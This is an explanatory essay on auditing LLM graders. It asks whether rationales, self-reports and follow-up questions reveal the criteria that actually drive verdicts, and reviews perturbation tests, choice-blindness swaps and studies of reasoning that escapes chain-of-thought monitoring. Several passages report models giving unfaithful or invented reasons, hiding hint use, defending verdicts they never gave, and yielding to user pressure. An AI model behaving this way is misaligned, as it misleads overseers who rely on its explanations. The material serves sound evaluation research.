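# Can questioning a model grader reveal the criteria it actually uses?

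## What a model grader is and what it means to use a criterion

A model grader is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. Many papers call it an LLM (large language model) judge. Its prompt contains the text, instructions on how to grade, and usually the question that the text answers. The grader returns a verdict, which is the score or the choice. Developers use model graders because essays, explanations and advice have no answer key that a simple program could check them against, and because human graders are slow and expensive.

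*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic ways to use a model as a grader. In pairwise comparison, the grader reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. The prompt can also include a reference solution, which helps with mathematics. GPT-4, the strongest grader tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

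They also listed explanations as an advantage of model graders. In one of their examples, two chatbots explain how a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. GPT-4, the grader, wrote that one answer was repetitive and lacked clear examples, and that the other was more helpful, relevant and detailed. An explanation of a single verdict, like this one, is a rationale. A user can also ask the grader how it grades in general, for instance how much weight it gives to clarity, and its answer is a self-report. Rationales and self-reports are easy to get, but they may not be true.

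Many graders also work from a rubric, a written set of criteria to apply. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, the grader is a model called Sabiá-4. It reads the exam question, a candidate model's answer and a list of yes-or-no criteria. It then marks each criterion as met or not met and adds a short justification that cites the relevant passage. An answer that meets three of four criteria earns 7.5 points out of 10, and a candidate's final result is its average over 880 subquestions. Sabiá-4 also wrote the criteria, using the official expected answers, and is one of the 21 candidates, which the paper notes as a possible circularity.

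*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in listing two uses for model graders besides ranking models: producing or labelling data, and improving models during training. In training, the grader's verdict can serve as a reward, and the developer's software repeatedly adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A quirk in the grader that would misrank some models on a benchmark then changes how the next model writes.

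### Three things called "the criteria"

The criteria a grader uses can mean the standards in its rubric, the reasons it writes down, or whatever actually affects its verdict, and these three can differ.

A rubric records what its author wanted. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) use measurement theory to describe how someone turns a concept, such as a good summary, into defined criteria. These criteria stand in for the concept and may miss parts of it. Further mismatches arise when the grader applies them. Chehbouni and Haddou's paper reviews earlier work which found that graders often substitute their own reading of a criterion for the one in the prompt, and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance.

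A rubric may not determine the verdict even when a grader follows it perfectly. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to a question about getting to campus, graded on four criteria. The first answer meets two of the criteria by naming two travel options and mentioning the cost. The second meets the other two by picking a single option and staying within twelve words. If the first two criteria weigh 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin. The rubric contains no weights, so it doesn't favor either answer, and a grader that picks a winner has added a rule that isn't in the rubric.

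Pan and colleagues call this silent value completion when the grader does not declare the rule it added. They found it in 29.8% of 400 such conflicts graded by GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model. In a stricter test, they gave six smaller models the exact result on each criterion, told them to name no winner when the criteria conflicted, and forbade majority voting. The models still named winners in some of the conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same winner after the two answers swapped positions, and every time that winner was the answer ahead on more criteria, just as majority voting would predict.

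A stated criterion is a feature that the grader gives as a reason in a rationale or self-report. A feature is an operative criterion if changing it, and nothing else, changes the verdict.

### Testing whether a criterion is operative

A feature is an operative criterion if the verdict counterfactually depends on it, meaning that changing only that feature would change the verdict. An auditor tests for this by making a perturbation, a controlled change to the graded text or the information around it, and running the grader again.

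Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, illustrate this with a hiring question. They asked GPT-3.5, now an old model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and included a line about each candidate's skills and character. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. If age, skills and character had driven the choice, the 26-year-old should have stayed ahead. The model's explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

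Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence that altering the question caused the change. Matton and colleagues therefore compare distributions of answers. They measure a concept's causal effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the altered question and those to the original, averaged over the alternative values the concept could take. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

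Three complications affect how to read such a test. First, it is hard to hold the rest fixed, because hardly any edit to a text changes just one thing. Second, a score can be overdetermined. If an answer is both wrong and rude, and either fault alone would earn the lowest score, correcting just one leaves the score unchanged, so neither fault appears to matter. Third, an operative criterion belongs to a grader together with its prompt, so a feature may count in one format and hardly at all in another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared graders' direct scores with their pairwise choices on the same answers and found widespread disagreement, though less for leading models. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) renumbered a rubric's levels while keeping their meanings and found that this affected every grader to some degree.

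### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the verdict, and plausible if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers repeatedly confused the two, and warned about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. People's ratings of an explanation cannot show that it is faithful, because the raters don't know how the model reached its output either and can only compare the explanation with what they expected. People would probably find the nurse explanations convincing, since skills and age are sensible things to mention.

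Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any short explanation leaves something out and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. Matton and colleagues offer one way to measure it. For each concept in a question, they take the causal effect described above and the rate at which the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across all the concepts. Gender in the nurse question has a large effect and a mention rate of zero, which lowers the correlation. But correlation ignores overall level, so a model that mentions every influence half as often as it should can still get a perfect score.

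Other researchers use other measures, which can give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and every test relies on a proxy.

### When "thorough" means "long"

Suppose a chatbot explains in 180 words why bread dough rises. It makes three points: yeast feeds on sugar, the yeast gives off carbon dioxide, and gluten traps the gas. It then repeats them in slightly different words. A grader gives the answer 8 out of 10 and praises its "thoroughness" in the rationale. An auditor deletes the repeated sentences, which cuts the answer to 110 words without losing any information. Over many runs, the grader gives the shortened answer 6 on average.

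The numbers are invented, but Zheng and colleagues ran a real version of this test. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding anything, and put the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%. These models date from 2023, so the figures provide little evidence about current graders.

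The obvious reading of the bread example is that the grader rewards length, and this may be right. On this reading, extra words raise the score directly, and the rationale mentions "thoroughness" because people often write that about high-scoring answers. Thoroughness and word count would then be competing explanations for the score, and the rationale gives the wrong one.

Another account fits the same two scores. The model may internally estimate how thorough the answer is and base its score on that estimate, which rises with length whether or not the extra words add anything. The rationale would then be an accurate report of what the score was based on, and the mistake would be in the estimate.

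Psychologists have a standard model for the second account, the lens model of judgement. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that a judge cannot observe a quality such as informativeness directly and has to infer it from concrete signs, such as length or formatting. "Thorough" then describes the quality as the judge perceives it, while "180 words" describes a property of the text that contributes to that perception. In the same study, human raters perceived longer AI answers as more factual and informative. For a model, "perceiving" a quality need only mean forming an intermediate estimate of it that affects the score.

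The auditor has to decide whether to describe criteria as concepts or as measured properties of the text before calling the rationale false. Explanations usually name concepts, as Matton and colleagues point out, and almost never word counts. Comparing the concepts in a rationale with measured properties of the text will therefore turn up many mismatches, some of which will come only from the difference in vocabulary. Chen and colleagues make the same point about people. When the weights that judges report do not match the weights estimated from their judgements, the judges may lack insight or judge inconsistently, or the analyst may have measured something other than what the judges meant.

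In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) padded summaries with redundant text to see whether five small open-weight models would reward the length and then rationalise it as "detail". Under a plain grading prompt, the padding shifted some verdicts towards the longer summary, and between 30% and 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding. This is good evidence that padding affects both the verdict and the wording, but it doesn't show that "detail" was a rationalisation, because a grader that mistook padding for detail would produce the same pattern.

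More perturbations can at least partly separate the accounts. The auditor could ask the grader to rate thoroughness alone. If the long and short bread answers get the same rating but the overall score still drops by two points, perceived thoroughness cannot explain the drop. If the rating drops too, length may still act through perceived thoroughness, although a good general impression of the long answer might have raised both its rating and its score. The auditor could then define thoroughness in the rubric as the number of distinct points. If this closed the gap in overall scores, it would suggest that length had affected the score through the grader's estimate of thoroughness. A remaining gap would suggest that length affects the score directly, though it could have both effects at once.

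The charitable account must be testable in this way. Otherwise, "perceived thoroughness" can be stretched to mean anything that raises a score, and no rationale could ever be wrong. Even where the account is correct, the word "thorough" misleads readers who take it to mean that the answer covers more material.

### Omitted, denied and invented reasons

If the auditor has done this work and length directly affects the score, the rationale could still be faulty in different ways, each requiring different evidence to establish.

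An omitted reason is an operative criterion that the rationale leaves out. To show that a grader has omitted one, a researcher must change a feature, see the verdict change, and find no mention of that feature in the rationale under any description. Omission is common. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found that irrelevant labels shift graders' verdicts while rationales rarely mention them. It is also the mildest fault, since two sentences of explanation cannot list everything. Whether a reason counts as omitted can depend on which text the researcher checks, because reasoning models write a working text before their visible answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced such a model's answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in the working text in 55.4% of them, and in neither place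 in 11.8%.

To show that a grader falsely denies using length as a criterion, an auditor has to ask whether length affected the score, get a "no", and have evidence that it did. A rationale that doesn't mention length is not a denial. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, placed hints in multiple-choice questions for 11 models, which mentioned the hints unprompted in only 20.7% of trials. Asked afterwards, they confirmed noticing them in 99.4%. This doesn't show that the models rarely deny a hint's influence, because noticing a hint is not the same as admitting that it changed the answer. A "yes" to a leading question is also weak evidence, since models that Mehta instructed to check for hints and report them reported some in 68.2% of control trials that contained none.

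Those false reports are a simple case of an invented reason, meaning a reason that the explanation names but that played no part in the verdict. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate kind. The researchers inserted into a model's working text a reason for leaving an item off a list, then asked the model why the item was missing. The models mostly gave unrelated, acceptable-sounding reasons. Hao and colleagues could tell that these were invented because they had supplied the real cause. An auditor examining an ordinary verdict doesn't know the real cause, and must show that changing the stated criterion leaves the verdict the same. Establishing this negative result takes many perturbations of different sizes, and overdetermination can make it misleading, because the verdict may stay the same when the grader did use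 the stated criterion but other criteria were enough to produce the same verdict.

We can check this for the bread answer by adding a fourth point that is true and new, and trimming the wording elsewhere to keep the length the same. If the score doesn't change, for this and other such additions, "thoroughness" in the sense of coverage starts to look like an invented reason. If the score rises, the rationale included a real reason but omitted another.

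## Ways of questioning a grader and what each answer can show

An auditor can ask the grader why the bread answer got 8 out of 10 in several ways, which differ in what the grader could be using to reply. It may be using its own earlier text, such as a rationale that already mentions thoroughness. It may be repeating the rubric in its prompt, or relying on general knowledge, since its training data contain plenty of writing about what makes an explanation good. Or it may have information about the calculations that produced the 8.

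Only the last of these is self-knowledge, though any of them can yield a true answer. Self-knowledge is possible in principle because a language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and for each one it can use internal results it computed for all the earlier text. If the grader estimated how thorough an answer was while reading it, that estimate may still be available when the grader writes its explanation. But the grader doesn't have to use the estimate, and an explanation written without it could look exactly the same.

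### Explaining before or after the score

The simplest method is to ask for a rationale after the score, with a prompt such as "Score this answer from 1 to 10, then explain your score in one sentence." Because the grader writes the score first, the wording of the explanation cannot have influenced it, but the score can influence the wording, since a text that opens with an 8 is likely to continue with praise.

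*BoRP* (2026), a paper on scoring dialogues, includes a prompt of this kind. It tells the model to formulate a one-sentence rationale and then base a score from 1 to 5 on it. But the output must be a single line with the score before the rationale, so a model that generates no text before that line cannot base the score on the written rationale.

This may not apply to reasoning models, because a rationale that comes after the score may summarise reasons from their working text. The auditor needs that text, not just the visible answer, to tell whether the reasons or the score came first.

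The alternative is to ask for the reasoning first, so that the written reasons can affect the score: "List the strengths and weaknesses of this answer, then score it from 1 to 10." *JPO* (2026), a study of models that predict criminal sentences, gives some evidence that this order matters. A teacher model wrote explanations for a student model to learn from. The teacher could see the correct judgment and, when free to explain it in any way, worked backwards from it. When the researchers made it reason forward from the facts instead, the student predicted sentences better and was much more likely to change its prediction after legal experts edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs. This effect of order came through training, so it doesn't show that swapping the order in a grader's prompt would do the same.

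Reasons given before a score can still be rationalisations, because the grader may lean towards a score as it reads and then write reasons to fit it. Tapwal and colleagues tried to limit this with a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The grader first writes a short note on each summary under each criterion, citing passages from the source, and cannot edit the notes afterwards. It then scores each criterion from the notes alone and adds up the scores to rank the summaries. The procedure made both verdicts and explanations markedly less sensitive to misleading cues. A grader that already favoured one summary could still pick flattering passages for its notes, so the result is better evidence that the verdicts are more robust than that the stated reasons are complete.

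*LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the early research, held that asking a grader to explain before giving its verdict improves the verdict in most cases. More recent results are mixed. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve graders compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, with and without a rationale before each verdict. They measured agreement with human preferences by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the three possible verdicts (first response, second response or tie). When the grader judged all five criteria in one call, asking for rationales raised the average score by 1.4 points. The whole gain came from three weak models that often failed to give a readable verdict, and six of the other nine got worse. When the grader judged each criterion in a separate call, rationales lowered the average by 1.5 points.

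The graders included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer current. Both are reasoning models, so they may have written out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for no rationale, which would make the comparison less clear.

Mikhailov and colleagues also looked at rationales for verdicts that the human annotators disagreed with. They showed rationales to readers who could not see the responses, and asked which response each rationale favoured. The readers identified the grader's verdict from 87% of these rationales and the human annotators' verdict from 2%. So even when the grader writes its reasons before its verdict, the reasons fit the verdict whether or not it is a good one. The fit is weak evidence of faithfulness, because we'd expect it both from a grader that followed its written reasons and from one that wrote reasons for a score it already favoured.

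### Graders that reason at length

Several pages of working might be harder to make up than one sentence of reasons, and so more trustworthy. But most of the evidence is about whether reasoning improves a grader's verdicts, not whether it discloses what influenced them. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared small Qwen 3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. For the largest, with 4 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points. It also made the verdicts steadier when another model had padded the worse response, with consistency rising from 73.9% to 83.5%. Jayarao and colleagues did not test whether the grader's reasoning mentioned the influences that remained.

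*Monitoring Monitorability* is closer to the question, although it studied models in general rather than graders. It found that an observer can typically learn more about a model's behaviour from a longer reasoning trace, which is the text the model writes as it works towards an answer. An auditor should therefore probably prefer a grader that reasons at length. The auditor should also read the trace as well as the visible rationale, because the models tested with misleading hints often acknowledged a hint only in the trace.

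How much a trace reveals also depends on whether the model needed to write it to do the task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why traces tend to reveal more on hard tasks. A model can do only so many steps in sequence before it must write something down, so a sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text, though a short one need not.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best model tested before it, the figure was about 6 minutes.

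Grading 180 words about bread is surely easier than that. A grader that can do this much without writing it down could reach a score of 8 before its trace begins. The trace may therefore omit criteria the grader used and include others it didn't, so it cannot serve as a list of them.

This problem will probably get worse. Ward, Gould and colleagues found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI linked unwritten reasoning to how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Developers are always trying to improve that prediction. Wang, Low and colleagues also found that later training can make models better at controlling what their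 traces contain.

### A score for each criterion

The auditor can also ask for numbers instead of reasons: "Rate this answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, clarity and thoroughness, then give an overall score." The grader may estimate the three qualities separately, or it may form one general impression and write three numbers to match, which psychologists call a halo effect when human raters do it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the halo effect as a reason for its default method of judging one criterion at a time.

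Separate calls stop the grader from copying its first score into the second, but they don't guarantee better judgements. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, splitting up the criteria made almost no difference to agreement with humans on average when the graders gave no rationales, and it lowered agreement for all twelve graders when they did.

The numbers also don't show what the grader took each word to mean. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how different papers instructed model graders to rate "fluency" on the same set of news summaries. One paper left the word undefined, another gave its own definition, and a third described the bottom of the scale as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. A 7 for fluency could mean something different under each set of instructions.

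Criterion scores are more useful for showing where an influence acts. The graders in *PRIMEAPE* picked the longer response more often than the human annotators did, by 6.5 percentage points for naturalness but only 1.4 for relevance. Longer responses also differed in content, so length itself may not be the cause. Still, an auditor could use this pattern to decide to test first whether padding affects judgments of naturalness.

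How much the three ratings reveal about the overall score depends on whether a program or the grader produces that score. If a program averages the ratings, each one necessarily affects the result, but it is still unclear what influences each rating. If the grader writes the overall score itself, the ratings may not have affected it.

### Weights, hypotheticals and direct questions

A general question asks the grader to describe its own criteria, such as "When you grade explanations, how much do accuracy, clarity and length matter to you?" The auditor can ask this before the grader has seen any answers, so that the reply can't be based on an earlier verdict. The grader can still draw on the rubric, if the prompt has one, on general knowledge, and on whatever it has learned about its own habits. General knowledge is enough to produce a plausible reply, since almost anyone would put accuracy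 first and length last. The reply is informative when it differs from what an outsider would guess and later tests confirm it. Asking for numerical weights makes the reply easier to check but doesn't change its possible sources.

A hypothetical question, such as "Would a shorter version of this answer have scored higher?", is more specific. The grader could answer by estimating a score for the shorter version, which requires no memory of how it reached the first score. It could also rely on the common advice that concise writing is better. Either way, the auditor can test the prediction by writing a shorter version and having the grader score it.

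Models have a mixed record when asked what change would reverse a decision. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied how models explain denials by rule-based systems, such as a rejected application for public housing. Three small models were given the rules and asked what the applicant should change. They proposed a usable change in 81% to 86% of cases, but making exactly that change got the request approved in only 17% to 21%. Stronger models do much better with the rules in the prompt, but this may not carry over to a grader whose actual criteria aren't written down. When Arunkumar removed the rules from the prompt for Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model tested, the share of its explanations that cited enough facts to reverse the decision fell from 97% to 58%.

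The most direct form is a question about one suspected influence, such as "Did the length of this answer affect your score?" This reveals the auditor's suspicion to the model. The model could then answer yes because its training data described length bias in graders, or no because it has learned that graders should ignore length.

Splitting the question into parts helps. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), a study of models that adjust their answers to a user's opinions, recorded separately whether the reasoning mentioned the user's preference, identified its source, and stated an intention to accommodate it. If a label names a famous author, the auditor could likewise ask the grader whether it saw the label, and then whether the label changed the score and in which direction.

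### The same conversation or a fresh one

The auditor can ask most of these questions in the conversation where the grader gave its score, or in a new one. In the same conversation, the grader can see its score and rationale. If the rationale praised thoroughness, the easiest consistent reply to "What mattered most?" is "thoroughness", which shows only that the grader can read what it wrote earlier. The grader might just as readily justify a score that someone else had typed in.

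A fresh context removes that text, but it also removes the internal results from the first grading, which were the model's most direct source of information about how it reached that verdict. If the auditor supplies the bread answer without the score, the model in effect grades it again and may reach a different number. If the auditor supplies both the answer and the 8, the model is explaining a score that could have come from any grader. In either case, the model has only general information about how it grades to explain the original score.

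So neither set-up is better in every case. Suppose the grader's rationale didn't mention length, but its reply to a later question in the same conversation lists length as a factor, and its reply in a fresh conversation doesn't. That would be a reason to look for self-knowledge, but the difference could also be chance, so the auditor would need to repeat both set-ups many times. If the two replies agree, the earlier conversation probably wasn't needed to produce the answer.

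An earlier question can also affect the answer to a later one. Arunkumar had GPT-6 Luna rate the overall quality of explanations of denials, either with no earlier question or right after asking it whether acting on the explanation would work. It rated a workable explanation above an unworkable one 94% of the time after the earlier question and 89% of the time without it, where chance is 50%. The earlier question helped here, presumably by drawing the model's attention to whether the advice would work. But if an auditor asks about length and then asks "What else mattered?", the first question may shape the second answer, so it is safer to ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

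### Wording that spoils the answer

A leading question contains the answer that the auditor expects, such as "You gave this an 8 because it was so thorough, didn't you?" *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) suggests how easily a reasonable-sounding explanation can sway a grader. It tested 14 graders that handle images as well as text. When plausible explanations were attached to wrong answers, the graders' rejection rate fell by about 13 percentage points. Of the answers that a grader had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted 36% to 39% when given a plausible one, compared with 10% when given an empty one. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more answers when explanations were attached. These graders were judging answers rather than describing themselves, but a grader may similarly accept a plausible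 reason that an auditor suggests for its score.

A neutrally worded question offers every possible outcome, as in "Did the answer's length raise your score, lower it or make no difference?" The auditor can also ask the same question about features that had no effect on the score in perturbation tests. If the grader's answers report an effect for those features too, its report that length mattered is weak evidence.

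A grader can also seem to reveal its criteria when it is only repeating the rubric. The *BoRP* prompt requires the rationale to refer strictly to the scoring criteria. A rationale that follows this instruction will name the rubric's criteria whatever produced the score, and will mention length only if the rubric lists it. The auditor can remove "thoroughness" from the rubric and see whether the grader still mentions it. If it doesn't, the grader may have been repeating the rubric, but the change could also have altered how it grades, so the scores need checking too.

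Asking for one sentence forces the grader to leave things out, and the auditor can't tell a concealed reason from one that didn't fit. Arunkumar's default prompt asked for two to four sentences. With three small models, lifting that limit in explanations addressed to the applicant raised the share that cited enough facts to reverse the decision by 10 to 25 percentage points. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised that share by 14 to 61 points for the 14 open models with most room to improve, and by at most 5 points for the frontier models, which already did well. But the small models' lists grew from an average of 3.3 facts to 4.6, and for ten of the eleven models, a larger share of those facts had nothing to do with the denial.

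## Does a grader defend a verdict it never gave?

An auditor can borrow a method from psychology to test whether a grader will justify a verdict it never gave. Researchers secretly replace the option a person chose with a different one, then ask the person to explain the choice. Someone who gives reasons for choosing the substitute cannot be reporting why they chose it, because they chose something else.

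In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

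Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including every swap they identified in later interviews raised the figure to at most 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot. Of the participants who missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice such a swap. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice these swaps "choice blindness".

Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the substituted face, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. A swap can therefore expose a false explanation in a single person, whereas earlier work, such as Nisbett and Wilson's, had found false explanations by comparing groups. Other participants described the face they had originally chosen, for instance by mentioning a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Raters found the explanations of swapped choices as detailed,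 emotional and confident as those of real choices. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people routinely make up reasons for their real choices too. The similarity alone doesn't establish this, since a true explanation and an invented one can sound the same.

### Swapped verdicts in annotation

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the trick with 50 paid annotators, who each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the rejected response labeled as the one they had picked. The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

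Annotators who failed to detect a swap did not necessarily confabulate, because someone who barely glanced at the second page and wrote from memory could still give true reasons. Wu used language models, with manual checks, to work out which response each justification described. In 21% of trials, the justification described the substituted response. One annotator praised a substitute as specific and accurate although it called Lucifer a planet. In 34.5% of trials, the justification matched the response the annotator had really chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either.

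Wu then tested fifteen models as graders, none of them a current frontier model. Each compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. Wu replied to each verdict like a satisfied user who had misread it, with a message such as "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that response stronger. A control condition used the same wording but named the response the model had chosen. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%.

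A grader accepted the false statement in only one of 100 pilot trials. In that trial, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After the false statement, it wrote that A was focused, clear and relevant, and that B introduced a confusing tangent.

In a third condition, Wu described the verdict correctly but argued against it, telling the model that the other response was much better and that it should reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. (Wu excluded two because a coding error had combined the pressure with the false statement.) Because the verdict was described correctly, the result reflects deference to users and doesn't show that the models had lost track of what they chose.

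### When the first turn holds only a label

The models still had their verdicts and reasons in the conversation, while the annotators could no longer see which response they had picked. To see how much the written reasons helped, Wu ran a version in which the first turn contained only a label, such as "B". DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

In the abstract, Wu presents it as a general result that blindness rises from near zero to over 50% without prior reasoning, and that models detect the false statement by shallow text matching instead of self-monitoring. But acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models and fell in one. Six models rejected the false statement almost every time, with or without reasoning in the first turn. Wu suggests that these six reread the original responses.

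Text matching doesn't fully explain the four increases either, because the label was still there and a single letter is enough to contradict the user. Two other possible explanations are that a model with no written reasons can defend the other response without contradicting itself, and that some of the label-only verdicts were already less settled. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that most graders became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation, although a few of the strongest stayed about as consistent on hard items.

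Wu found that models accepted the false statement more often when their first preference was "weak", which in this study meant that it disagreed with the human annotators' choice. A model that accepted the statement in such a case was moving towards the annotators' choice, so it may have been correcting a poor verdict.

### What accepting and rejecting can mean

A model that accepts the false statement may be complying with the user's request to explain why A is stronger, rather than confabulating. It can argue for A without treating A as its earlier verdict, as a debater argues an assigned side. It may also have changed its verdict. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, the second reply opens with a new choice of A. The model resembles the people holding the wrong photograph only if it takes the false statement as a record of its own choice and then explains that choice. Wu's acceptance rate doesn't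 distinguish these cases.

An auditor could partly separate them by asking the model, in another copy of the conversation, which response it picked in its first message. A model that correctly answers "B" there but defends A after the false statement probably hasn't mistaken A for its original choice.

If the model was complying when it accepted the verdict, its original rationale for B may still have been faithful. If it was confabulating, it built its explanation from the verdict it took to be its own, and it may explain its real verdicts the same way. In either case, the model wrote a reasonable-sounding case for a verdict it hadn't given, so a reasonable-sounding case for its actual verdict is weak evidence of how it reached that verdict.

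Rejection of the false statement reveals even less about the rationale. The verdict is in the conversation, so a grader can correct the user by rereading it, even if it invented every reason in its first rationale. The nine models that almost never accepted the false statement showed a useful ability to keep track of a conversation, but their rationales could still be unfaithful.

### Changing the record itself

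Editing the conversation so that no true record of the model's answer remains is a closer match to the swapped photograph. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, using everyday preferences such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model had answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted an earlier reply in which the model appeared to favour the opposite option, and asked for a final answer. Afterwards, they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

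Across this method and two others for planting text, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, and it never flagged an unaltered conversation. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, the model returned to its usual preference without flagging anything in 28% of trials. A model can do that by answering the question afresh, without recognising that it didn't write the inserted reply.

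Some evidence suggests that a model can use more than the visible text to disown a reply. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put an unlikely word into a model's reply, and the model disowned it when asked. They then repeated this after adding the internal pattern for that word's concept to the model's processing of the earlier text. This time the model said the word was intentional and made up a reason for using it. The model therefore seems to have checked the word partly against internal traces of what it had been about to write, which is a form of self-knowledge, but its explanation was still false. Even a grader that can correctly recognise a verdict as its own may be unable to explain accurately why it gave it.

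A grader might not check whether it gave a verdict unless someone asks. G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that models can report that someone else wrote the start of their reply, but the mechanism for this operates only just before they answer a question about it. A grader asked only "Why did you choose A?" might therefore explain a planted verdict that it would have disowned if asked whether the verdict was its own.

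### Sticking to an answer shown as its own

Models also tend to stand by an answer that the conversation presents as theirs. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. In a second prompt, they gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it change its answer. It changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see its first choice and 32.5% when they had replaced that choice with "xx". Seeing its first choice also raised the model's confidence in that choice by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this gave it no new information about the city.

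This is choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. The effect disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from a different model. It then changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those it couldn't. The effect seems to depend on whether the answer is presented as the model's own, and not just on whether it appears in the prompt.

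The model doesn't always defend a planted answer. When the researchers planted a wrong answer as the model's own on an easy task, picking the even number out of two, the model abandoned it 74.5% of the time. A grader would probably also abandon an obviously absurd planted verdict. But many verdicts are closer to the latitude questions, where the model is less sure.

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) studied evaluation tasks directly. The strength of choice-supportive bias varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and how much of the earlier context remained. The bias grew when the agents perceived that they were in control, and it may be weaker in larger models. It could affect new verdicts as well as explanations. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that a grader's earlier score can remain in the prompt of a later call,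 for example as a tag on a revised text.

### Explanations that follow a random draw

An auditor can also get swapped verdicts without telling the grader anything false. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software running it often picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a grader gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 40%, two identical runs can end in different verdicts. The model's computation was the same in both runs until the draw, so no reason formed before then can explain why one run ended in A and the other in B.

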